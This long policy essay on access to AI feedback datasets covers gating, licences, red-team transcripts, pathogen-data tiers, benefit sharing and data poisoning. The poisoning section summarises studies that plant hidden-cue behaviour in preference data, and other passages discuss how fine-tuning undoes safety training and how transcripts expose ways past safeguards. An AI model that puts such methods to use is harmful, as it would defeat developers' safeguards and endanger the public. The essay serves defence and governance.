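Most open feedback datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. An owner can leave a dataset open or require users to request access. With automatic approval, a user logs in, accepts the terms, shares a username and email address with the owner, and can download the files at once. With manual approval, the owner decides on each request. In both cases, the owner can add questions to the request form, such as the user's employer or intended use.

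| Check | UK Biobank | Automatic approval | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is applying | Staff vet the person and institution | An account with an email address | Whatever the owner chooses to verify |
| Purpose | Staff review it | The owner may ask, but nobody reads the answer first | The owner reads it |
| Who accepts the terms | The institution signs | One person clicks | One person clicks |
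| After access | Annual reports, audits, required deletion | Nothing by default | Nothing by default |

Automatic approval gives the owner a list of email addresses, which is useful for telling users about an error or a withdrawal. It is a weak barrier because anyone can open an account under a false name. Manual approval, as for WildChat's full version, can be stricter, but this depends largely on how much time the owner has to review requests. An owner can also revoke a user's access on Hugging Face, which stops new downloads but doesn't delete the copy the user already has.

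Some dataset owners rely on a licence instead of controlling access. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, for example, has a non-commercial licence. This may deter a company from training a product on the data, but it does little to protect contributors' privacy, because someone who identifies a contributor out of spite, without making money from it, hasn't broken the non-commercial condition.

### Whether PRISM's prohibition follows the copies

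Under PRISM's terms, users agree not to re-identify anyone in the dataset, including by combining it with other sources. The human-written text has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, change and republish it, even for profit, if they credit the source. The models' answers have a non-commercial licence.

Suppose a company downloads PRISM, merges the participants' messages with those from other datasets and publishes the result with proper credit. A stranger then downloads the merged file and tries to identify the contributors. The company agreed to PRISM's terms, which prohibit re-identification, but the stranger did not, and Kirk and colleagues have no contract with him. Their licence doesn't help either, because it covers copying and similar acts, and someone can re-identify a contributor without copying anything. Under the licence, any other agreement about the material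 is also separate from the licence itself. The company could repeat the prohibition in its own terms, but the licence doesn't require it to.

The contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but privacy law can also cover others who obtain a copy of the data. In the UK, for example, it has been an offence since 2018 to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without permission from the organisation responsible for de-identifying it, though there are some defences, including the public interest. This law is hard to enforce against someone outside the contract, because somebody must first notice the re-identification and then find the person responsible in a country where the law applies.

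The owners of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, chose stricter terms. Users may not try to identify anyone or pass the data to others, and must delete their copies if the owners ask. On paper, this closes the gap in PRISM's arrangement, but it prevents researchers from publishing a corrected or combined version, which PRISM allows for its messages. If a copy appeared on another website, the owners might be unable to tell who had put it there.

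Following the example of UK Biobank's participant codes, the owner of a feedback dataset could give each approved user a different set of annotator IDs and keep a private record of who received which set. The owner could then trace a leaked file to the user who received it, unless that user had removed the IDs. A program could generate the sets at almost no cost. The owner would need to give anyone replicating a study the same set as the original team, or a table for converting between the two.

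### Four releases and four levels of access

Under open access, anyone can download the data. Registered access requires users to prove who they are and accept terms, but nobody reviews their project. Under controlled access, a committee also approves the project's purpose, and the user's institution signs an agreement. With analyse-in-place access, an approved user works on a secure platform and exports only checked results. The table assigns each of four typical releases to one of these levels.

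| Release | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels without annotator IDs | Open | A single choice says almost nothing about the person who made it |
| Labels with IDs and demographics | Registered | The link creates some risk, but most uses are similar and harmless |
| Red-team transcripts | Controlled | The risk depends on what the user intends to do |
| Raw interviews | Analyse in place | The text identifies people, and redaction would spoil it |

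Once the owner has removed conversations that would expose someone like Dana, restricting access to labels that carry no IDs would protect very little. It would also obstruct the many studies that need only messages, answers and choices.

Review by an access committee would add little for preference labels released with annotator IDs, because nearly every applicant would give the same acceptable purpose. It is more useful to verify applicants' identities, ban re-identification and redistribution, and give each data user a different set of annotator IDs. This holds only if the demographic categories are broad and the release leaves out annotators' written reasons. Exact profiles, such as that of a Malawian widow in Estonia, should be under controlled access.

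A committee would have to judge each request for red-team transcripts carefully, because the same file could help one applicant repair a chatbot and another attack it. The committee would need a member who can judge whether the attacks still work. Approved users should probably be able to download the transcripts, because many will want to run the attacks against their own models or train filters on them, which would be difficult on somebody else's platform. The owner can leave out the numbers that link a contributor's transcripts unless a project needs them. Anthropic's transcripts have been public since 2022, so gating them now would achieve little.

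Raw interviews need the most protection because AI agents can identify some speakers cheaply. The platform should have no connection to the open web, so that an agent cannot look up clues from the interviews. It would also need to supply its own language models, since pasting an interview into an outside chatbot exports the data. Users would also have to sign an agreement, because someone could still memorise a telling detail or photograph the screen. Reviewers would check any quotations researchers want to publish and any trained models they want to take away. Manual checks should be affordable because an interview collection is likely to have dozens or hundreds of users, far fewer than UK Biobank's 28,582.

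### Whether gates favour established institutions

Access controls can exclude capable people for reasons unrelated to risk. UK Biobank's rules require an institution with a record of health research, so an independent researcher cannot apply alone, and a new institute may struggle to qualify. Large universities have lawyers who regularly handle data agreements, while a small charity may have nobody to sign one. Platform users often have to pay for computing as well. Inoue and Viberg Johansson note that institutions and countries differ in what they can afford, and call for shared infrastructure and training.

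The problem may be worse for feedback data, because useful criticism of AI companies often comes from small groups, journalists and individuals. A company that wanted to avoid an audit could cite their lack of credentials as a reason to refuse them access.

The UK Biobank leak weakens the case for relying on credentials. The hospitals involved were established institutions that had passed every check, and the weak points were a shared login and an uninspected export. An independent researcher working on a platform with an airlock that checks exports may pose less risk than a famous university that has downloaded a copy of the data.

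Owners of feedback datasets could verify applicants' identity without requiring a prestigious employer. For controlled data, a university, library or charity could sign on behalf of an independent applicant and take responsibility for the applicant's conduct. NIH's All of Us programme charges no fee for access, and dataset owners could do the same and offer some free computing to applicants without a grant. They could also set a deadline for decisions (the early dbGaP committee took a median of 8 days), publish the reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to someone outside the organisation.

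Some unfairness would remain, since forms and waiting burden a person working alone more than they burden a large laboratory. That is a good reason to put as much as possible in the open level and to ask the owner to justify each field it restricts.

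## Misuse of feedback data by people who obtain it

People who obtain a feedback dataset can also harm members of the public who never contributed to it. They could train a model to prefer answers that contributors marked as harmful, learn from red-team transcripts how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, or alter a dataset that other developers then train on. None of this requires them to identify anyone, so removing names does not prevent it.

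How much a release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is how much more harm someone could do with the dataset than without it. Anyone can already download capable open-weight models and many examples of harmful conversations, so a dataset that is very unpleasant to read can still add almost no risk.

### Training a model towards harmful answers

Someone with labels that mark one answer as more harmful than another can train a model either to avoid harmful answers or to produce them. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this when they released Anthropic's red-team transcripts, and pointed to GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained on toxic forum posts and put online in 2022. GPT-4chan shows how easily someone can build a harmful model from public data, but the researcher built it without a feedback dataset.

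Further training can also easily undo safety training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps restored, at negligible cost, abilities that safety training had suppressed. Developers can make this harder by removing dangerous material from the data before they train the model. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the effect of this removal in one language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100, if a suitable dataset were available.

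Many people would not need to retrain a model to get answers to risky requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky biology requests. The most permissive, an open-weight model, answered 379, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. A dataset that made the most permissive model more willing to help could therefore get it to answer at most 19 more of these requests.

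Marshall and colleagues counted answers that contained what the user asked for, without checking whether they were correct. They note that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. But the gap may be small for some tasks. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports an informal comparison on a single question about a diagnostic laboratory method, in which an expert gave 85% to two open-weight models and 75% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

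Training on preference labels mostly changes which responses a model will give and adds little new information to it. Someone who already has a permissive model would therefore gain very little from a dataset like HH. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared people with and without a preference dataset. But the labels would have to be surprisingly useful for misuse to change the conclusion. Developers also use the same labels to make models safer.

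### What red-team transcripts reveal

A transcript can expose dangerous information in the model's answer, or a method that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming transcripts contain less dangerous information than their subject suggests. The most common topics in a sample of 1,000 were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest behaviour and bullying. Some crowdworkers asked about weapons or drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues were unsure they had the expertise to judge the answers.

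A current model could give much better answers than an older one. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. If those safeguards failed, a transcript of the conversation might contain correct instructions, which would stay dangerous after Anthropic fixed the weakness.

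The effect on what people can do in a laboratory is less clear. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' performance on virology-related tasks. The novices who had this help showed signs of improvement on individual steps, and so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. Models have also improved since then.

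A method for getting past safeguards usually becomes outdated sooner than dangerous information does. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models weeks later, the share of risky requests refused had risen by 28 percentage points for one model and fallen by 15 and 12 points for two others, so an attack that failed in May might have worked in July. Behaviour is not always this unstable. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, shows mostly flat scores between early October and early November.

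Weaknesses that many models share are more worrying. Marshall and colleagues found one theme on which most of the 52 models answered every risky request. A transcript on that theme could help someone misuse models from several developers, and a fix by one company would not protect other companies' models. The researchers reported the problem but did not name the theme.

An old transcript therefore adds little to what a capable misuser can already do, but a new one could add a good deal if it shows how to get dangerous help from a closed model stronger than any open-weight model.

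### The 2022 case for release

Ganguli and colleagues listed their reasons for and against releasing the transcripts. They wanted to encourage a norm of sharing safety failures, and expected other researchers to use the data to build filters and study automated attacks. An earlier, smaller red-team dataset had already proved useful. Theirs cost at least $60,000 in crowdworker payments, and at least ten times as much with engineering and computing included, so few outsiders could afford to collect their own.

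The arguments raised against releasing the data were that it could be used to train harmful models, distress readers, reveal personal details left in it and expose unknown weaknesses in deployed systems. Another concern was that people would publicise the worst examples and embarrass Anthropic. This is a poor reason for secrecy, since embarrassment may push a company to fix a problem.

There are still strong reasons to share failures in 2026, but they no longer justify publishing every transcript. Anthropic had no public chatbot in August 2022, so the transcripts it released revealed little about products that people could use. The same release from a current model could expose a service with millions of users. Automated attacks have made ordinary red-team data easier to produce, but expert data still takes a lot of work. BioTIER's 542 prompts, for example, came from 15 specialists and went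 through three rounds of review.

Red-team data is also no longer scarce. The interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examined 100 search results on Hugging Face and found that many of the lower-ranked ones duplicated earlier datasets. Another ordinary collection would add little for attackers or defenders.

### How the pathogen-data proposal works

Pathogen data is a closer precedent for red-team transcripts than human genomes are, because someone could use either to harm the public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it, with safeguards that build up from one level to the next.

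| Level | What a model could learn | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, records of use, checks for unusual activity |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families likely to cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
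| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use and a trusted research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural ones, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening and a more closely monitored research environment |

Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode about the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues would also require quick decisions and a right of appeal.

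The proposal depends on models needing the restricted data to gain the dangerous ability. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained some models on all available proteins and others on all but the viral ones. Enlarging the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved both groups' predictions of the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the models trained without viral data improved only about 36% as much as the others (with a wide margin of error), but on other proteins they improved 99% as much.

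Removing the viral data reduced the models' performance, but further training on the missing sequences restored it for less than $80, even in the largest model. This supports controlling new data that a misuser could not get elsewhere, and suggests that removing public data from one model achieves little by itself. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They published their findings but withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

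Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak first, and early delays could do the most harm.

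### Whether the levels fit red-team transcripts

The best idea to borrow is to grade data by what it enables people to do, not by how alarming its subject is. An attacker may gain nothing from a transcript full of slurs but learn of a serious model weakness from a polite one. Leaving most data unrestricted and focusing on new data also make sense for transcripts.

Three differences would require changes:

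- A virus does not change because someone publishes data about it, but a developer can fix a chatbot. Transcript grades therefore need review dates.
- Models need large amounts of pathogen data to learn from, so limiting how much each user can download helps. A single transcript may be enough to reveal a weakness.
- Pathogen experiments require laboratories and expertise, but anyone with access to a chatbot can produce a red-team transcript. Closing one collection may not keep others from finding the same weakness.

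BioTIER's own grading is a closer model for grading transcripts because it sorts written requests. Its narrowest set covers information that could contribute to a catastrophe and that models should withhold from general users. A second set covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the last covers biology that everyone should be able to ask about. These sets are based on dangerous content, but transcripts must also be graded on whether an attack still works.

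| What the transcript contains | Who could see it | Effect of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive text, but no dangerous information or useful attack | Anyone, with a warning | None |
| An attack that has stopped working on the major models | Registered users | Already fixed; retest occasionally |
| An attack that still works | Affected developers and vetted researchers | Wider release after retesting |
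| Correct information that could help cause mass harm | A few specialists on a secure platform | None, because the information stays dangerous |

Controlled access remains a sensible default for new transcripts until someone has graded them. Each grade needs clear criteria. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels 1 to 4. They call these definitions preliminary and want experts to replace them with precise lists.

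Human judgement alone would be a weak basis for grading transcripts, since reviewers of Anthropic's sample often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. It is easier to test whether an attack still works. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each model, and a grading team could do the same with an attack before deciding who may see it.

### Partial and delayed release

An owner can publish what researchers need to understand a weakness without publishing the full conversation. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models reveal about risky biomedical subjects, publishes its categories, summaries of its 24 scenarios, scoring rules, analysis code and overall results. It replaces sensitive details in the published examples with placeholders and restricts access to the rest. Outsiders can check the scoring method and the arithmetic, but not whether the researchers scored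 each hidden answer correctly.

Releasing categories without text reveals even less. An owner could list each attack's broad subject, date, model and outcome, so that researchers could see which problems were becoming more common. But they could not train a filter on such a list, and even a category can reveal too much if almost every attack in it succeeds. Marshall and colleagues therefore had good reason to withhold the name of the theme that most models failed on.

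Better AI agents may also make partial release less protective. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether agents can recreate biological tools from limited published information. The institute expects agents to get better at this. An agent might similarly turn a detailed summary of a weakness into a working attack, so owners should test summaries before publishing them.

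Delaying publication of test findings gives developers time to act on them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case, involving an OpenAI model. SecureBio received early access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's public release.

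The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection and not in the finished product. The process still shows that outsiders can report a problem, check the fix and inform the public within weeks, though it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Researchers should agree on a publication date in advance, so that a company cannot keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. They should also warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

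Some safety researchers will need full transcripts before a fix exists. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the pathogen proposal, similarly argues that legitimate researchers should have access to biological data, but not through anonymous downloads. An access committee could vet researchers who request transcripts.

### Corrupted datasets

Data poisoning means altering training data so that models learn something their developers did not intend. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3% of the HH dataset and trained 22 open-weight models on it, aiming to make them mention a chosen company, politician or political issue whenever a message contained a hidden cue. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

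Most of the models behaved almost normally without the cue, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for one with 32 billion. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

*SAFER* (2025) summarises studies in which researchers manipulated models by altering only 0.3–0.5% of the preference data. A single prolific contributor could supply that much, since HH's most active early crowdworkers each produced about 4% of the data on average. But in the study that altered 0.3%, the researchers selected the labels for their effect, and a crowdworker could not choose as freely.

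Errors can also spread when developers combine datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a mixture of about 796,000 comparisons from eight sources, with HH's helpfulness data making up 14%. If someone had altered 3% of that data, about 0.4% of the whole mixture would be corrupt. That is still within the range that worked in the smaller studies, though the result would depend on which comparisons they had altered.

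Open-weight models do not reduce this marginal risk, because the attacker wants to influence a model that someone else is training. Restricting who can download the data does little to prevent the attack, because downloading a dataset does not let anyone change the original. An attacker would have to become a contributor, gain control of the owner's files or persuade people to use an altered copy.

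Provenance records, which show where data came from and what has happened to it since, make corruption easier to trace. A feedback dataset's records should show when and how each comparison was collected, which model wrote the answers, and who made any later changes. The owner can keep contributors' IDs private while using them to find every label from a suspicious account. Fu and colleagues note that developers usually lack a history this complete. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs for pathogen data, but warn that every tool and storage system must record changes consistently and that people often resist the extra administration.

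Owners should also give each release a version number, keep old versions and publish a list of changes. A signed release lets users check that they have the right file:

1. The owner runs the file through a program that computes a short digital fingerprint. Changing even one label changes the fingerprint.
2. The owner signs the fingerprint with a secret key and publishes the signature.
3. A user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the owner's public key.

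The check fails if someone has altered the copy. It cannot show that the original contributors were honest, so owners still need to look for unusual patterns before signing. Someone must also maintain the dataset. According to the datasheet for Anthropic's red-team transcripts, the company hosts the data but does not maintain it, and there is no list of errors or plan for updates. A researcher who found a corrupted record could report it, but users would have no corrected version to switch to.

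Deleting suspicious records may not be enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models trained on another model's example answers and found that filtering out examples of an unwanted behaviour often failed to remove it. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They studied inherited habits, not deliberate sabotage of preference labels, so the same may not hold for poisoned data. A developer who discovers corruption should still retrain from a version that predates it, if one exists, and test the new model for the unwanted behaviour.

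### What would justify closing a dataset

An owner who restricts access to a dataset should be able to show that it gives people a harmful ability they could not easily get elsewhere. The most direct evidence would come from a controlled comparison on a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. Two groups of similar skill would use the same open-weight models and public examples, but only one would also have the dataset. If that group did much better, and the task was a good substitute for the real harm, the owner would have strong grounds for restricting access.

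Such trials are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically run them for every danger. In urgent cases, it should be enough for independent testers to confirm that a transcript shows an unfixed weakness in a widely used model, or for specialists to confirm that it contains correct information that could help cause mass harm. A disturbing subject, or the possibility that someone could train a bad model on the data, should not be enough.

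Closing a dataset must also have a realistic chance of reducing access. It probably would for an unpublished collection, but probably not for one that people have been copying since 2022. If the data is corrupted, the owner should withdraw the affected version and issue a corrected one instead of closing the dataset permanently. The owner should also consider whether withholding a few records would be enough, since closing the rest would then deprive researchers of data without making anyone safer.

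An emergency closure should come with a date for review. NIH's withdrawal of summary statistics in 2008 lasted ten years. For a closure prompted by a weakness in a chatbot, a first review after a month or two would be more appropriate, because the developer may have fixed the weakness by then.

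## Sharing benefits with contributors

Consent forms and access controls protect contributors from harm but give them nothing in return for their data. Benefit sharing means giving money, knowledge, capacity or a say in decisions to the people or communities who supplied data. Geneticists have discussed it since the 1990s but have delivered much less than they promised.

| Form | In genomics | With chatbot feedback |
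|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of a drug company's profits | A share of a chatbot's revenue |
| Results | A plain summary of what the study found | A report on how people's choices changed the model |
| Local capacity | Laboratories and training in the donors' country | Computing and training for researchers who speak the contributors' languages |
| Credit | Authorship for local scientists | An acknowledgement by name |
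| A say in decisions | A seat on the committee that approves uses | A vote on the rules for the dataset |

Crediting contributors to a feedback dataset by name reveals who took part, which makes re-identification easier. Dataset owners should therefore name only people who ask to be credited, and should never link the names to annotator IDs.

### Promises and settlements in genomics

In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, published its *Statement on Benefit Sharing*. The committee proposed that companies give a percentage of their annual net profit, for example 1–3%, to healthcare or humanitarian work. By then, private spending on genetic research had overtaken public spending.

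The committee did not want participants to profit personally. Researchers could repay them for their time and expenses, but the prospect of a benefit should not persuade anyone to take part. If research on a small group with a rare gene helped patients elsewhere, the committee thought that every member of the group might deserve a benefit, including those who had given no DNA, because rewarding only the donors could divide the community. Even if the research made no profit, researchers should thank participants and tell them the results in language they could understand.

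HUGO had no legal power to collect the money, as the Canadian medical journal CMAJ noted at the time. *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, an editorial defending the figure, gives one similar example, the Canadian company Newfound Genomics, which gave 1% of its net profits to a charitable trust.

Some families have gone to court instead. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. The cells, known as HeLa, were the first to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory, and companies still use them to develop drugs. *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) reports that her estate settled with Thermo Fisher in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March 2026. A fourth case, against Ultragenyx, was still open. The law firm Seeger Weiss describes all three settlements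 as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the family received a meaningful share of the profits. The settlements also leave the legal question undecided, as the Havasupai case did.

The Lacks family had already obtained a different benefit, a say in access to the HeLa genome, without suing. In 2013 NIH put the genome under controlled access and gave two relatives seats on the six-member group that reviews applications. This arrangement didn't require anyone to calculate what the cells were worth.

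### Agreeing on benefits in advance

In 2017 San communities in South Africa issued a research code, some years after geneticists had published San genomes without consulting San leaders. Under the code, researchers should discuss benefits with the community before they start. Its examples of benefits include joint research, training and work as translators, all of which a project can provide even if it never earns money.

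The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply a similar idea to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR requirement while the people it describes gain nothing and have no influence over it. Authority to control is the hardest CARE principle to combine with an open download, because a community cannot refuse particular uses if anyone can download the data without asking.

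The H3Africa programme, funded by NIH and the Wellcome Trust, supported genomic research led by African institutions. Ekusai Sebatta, Kyaddondo and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of the ethical-regulatory practices for genomic data sharing*, recommend it as a model of shared decision-making. But none of the eight data sharing agreements they read, from three leading research institutions in Uganda, mentioned benefit sharing. A fourth institution declined to show them its documents. Uganda's 2025 guidelines leave benefit sharing to the contract between the research partners, which favours the partner with more money and better lawyers.

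*Context of data sharing practices in collaborative human genomic research* (Ekusai-Sebatta, Ocan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Three described fears of exploitation, often based on past experience, and three cited the lack of benefit-sharing models in existing rules as a problem. Some interviewees worried that companies would use African data to develop drugs and then sell them back at prices few Africans could afford. Others said that local scientists did most of the collecting but gained least, because colleagues abroad did the analysis and wrote the papers.

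The review is better evidence of researchers' views than of donors' views. Nine of the 11 studies were purely qualitative, and most of the people interviewed were scientists, ethics committee members or officials. Only one study included patients and their families. The review also counts the studies in which a concern came up, which is a poor measure of how many people share it.

### The Cali Fund

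In 2024 the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund, the most ambitious attempt to make companies pay for genetic data. The fund applies to genetic sequences from plants, animals, fungi and microbes in public databases. Companies owe it nothing for using human genomes, because the parties had reaffirmed decades earlier that human genetic resources fall outside the treaty.

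Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), large companies that benefit from sequence data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed industries include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to genetic data. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Universities and public databases do not have to pay.

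The fund had collected $7,085 from three small contributions by 20 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. At the 1% rate, a single company with a profit of about $700,000 would pay $7,085.

Payment is voluntary, and a company that pays gains no advantage over competitors that don't. One policy adviser told the newspaper that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was discussing one. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and whether a certificate of payment will protect them from having to pay again under national law. A drug industry representative said the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

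The Cali Fund is supposed to cover its own running costs. Its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that it could not afford a permanent secretariat in 2025, so staff of the Convention on Biological Diversity ran it part-time. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still nearly empty when governments ended the convention's next conference on 31 October. The conference president's draft decision would have kept the payment rates and allowed early payouts only if the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

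Dividing the money fairly would also be hard. Makowska Curran (2026) modelled several formulas and found that giving priority to the places the genetic data came from would send nearly half the money to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states. A feedback royalty based on the number of labels from each country could have a similar effect, because most of the money would go to the countries where companies already recruit the most labelers.

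### What feedback contributors receive now

Most feedback contributors receive only a wage or a fee. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour, or about $11, in late 2023. The minimum wage for most British adults was then £10.42, although it does not cover self-employed crowdworkers. Community Alignment's contributors earned $28–90 an hour, so even the lowest rate was about two and a half times PRISM's. A university team with a limited budget may struggle to match what a company can pay.

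Anthropic's red-team payments are known only as a total of at least $60,000, which is about $1.54 for each of the 38,961 attacks, or $185 for each of the 324 contributors. Payments per contributor varied widely because the work was so unevenly divided. WildChat's users received only free use of a chatbot.

Pay can be far lower when a developer hires annotators through an outsourcing company. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Their employer, Sama, did the work for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between a tenth and a sixth of that. Sama replied that the rate also covered its other costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after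 tax.

Workers told Time they had to read 150–250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Time interviewed said the material had harmed them mentally, and that counselling was too rare or did not help. The case shows why a dataset's documentation should state what the developer paid, what workers took home, the daily quota, and the support available for distressing tasks. It covers only one set of contracts from 2021, so it cannot establish what annotators earn in 2026.

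Kirk and colleagues concede that PRISM's contributors are not guaranteed a share of any profits from their data. The licence allows commercial use of their words, so a contributor who earned £9 could help improve a product that earns millions.

### Proposals for sharing more

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) proposes that developers give people an ownership stake or governance rights in return for feedback. Huang and Siddarth note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed interest in giving credits to users whose feedback improved ChatGPT. Credits would cost a company little, but they are worth little to someone who needs money for rent. They also give contributors no influence over the model.

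A right to take part in governance would need to specify which decisions it covers. Contributors could elect members of the committee that decides who may use their dataset, much as the Lacks relatives help decide who may use the HeLa genome. Contributors could also vote on whether to allow commercial training. Giving them a vote on the design of the whole chatbot would be harder to justify, because the design also affects users and the public, most of whom never contributed labels.

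Collective bargaining would let annotators negotiate pay, quotas, counselling and rules for reuse as a group. A developer can easily replace one annotator who refuses a bad contract, but cannot quickly replace several hundred trained annotators in the middle of a project. Bargaining is difficult for crowdworkers, who seldom know one another, and competition law may limit price agreements among self-employed people. An outsourcing company can also move the work to a country with weaker unions. Still, bargaining would directly address low pay and bad conditions, which a share of future profits would not.

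Under another proposal, a community would hold the dataset and license it to developers. Huang and Siddarth suggest that non-profit data trusts could negotiate for people with a clearly defined set of data, such as a group of artists. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, did something similar when it built speech-recognition software from recordings of spoken Māori and kept control of the recordings. This arrangement comes closest to the CARE principles, but it needs an organisation that contributors trust and enough money to run it. PRISM's participants are spread across 38 countries and have no such organisation.

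Developers could also promise a chatbot that works well in the contributors' languages. About two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are not in English, so the people who wrote them could reasonably expect better answers in their own languages. A developer could test the model in each language before and after training and publish the scores. The chatbot would also have to be affordable, or contributors would be priced out of it, as African researchers expect patients to be priced out of new drugs.

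### What a royalty would pay one person

Suppose a company makes a net profit of $1 billion from a chatbot in one year and gives 1% of it, the bottom of HUGO's range, to feedback contributors. That makes $10 million. If everyone receives an equal share, then

payment per person = profit × royalty rate / number of contributors

The result depends mostly on how many people qualify. The second and third group sizes below are invented.

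| Who shares the $10 million | People | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to one dataset the size of Community Alignment | 3,603 | $2,775 |
| Contributors to all the feedback data the company bought | 100,000 | $100 |
| Everyone who ever rated an answer in the app | 50 million | $0.20 |

A payment of $2,775 is unlikely, because a commercial chatbot usually draws on many datasets. A payment of $100 is more plausible and would still matter to some people. It would more than double the earnings of someone paid $84 for three hours' work. If each payment were only 20 cents, sending it would probably cost more than the payment itself, so the company would do better to spend the $10 million on something contributors could use together.

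Paying by the label would give very different results. In a group like Anthropic's red-teamers, where about 50 of 324 people did 80% of the work, each of the 50 would receive about $160,000 and each of the others about $7,300. Paying by the hour would be fairer, since it would not reward people for rushing.

A royalty on profit also pays contributors nothing when a company makes a loss. Under the Cali Fund's other rate, 0.1% of revenue, a company with sales of $10 billion would owe $10 million even if it made a loss. But companies may choose between the two rates, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide for Database Users*, so a company making a loss could choose the profit rate and pay nothing. A royalty for feedback contributors should therefore be based on revenue alone.

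Even a well-written agreement may produce little. In 2003 the San secured 6% of a South African research council's royalties from a planned appetite suppressant, made from a plant that San hunters had traditionally chewed. The companies developing it later abandoned it, and the San received very little. Higher pay is more certain and reaches contributors sooner. Paying all 1,500 of PRISM's contributors an extra £3 an hour would have cost £4,500 for each hour that each person worked.

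### Objections to benefit sharing

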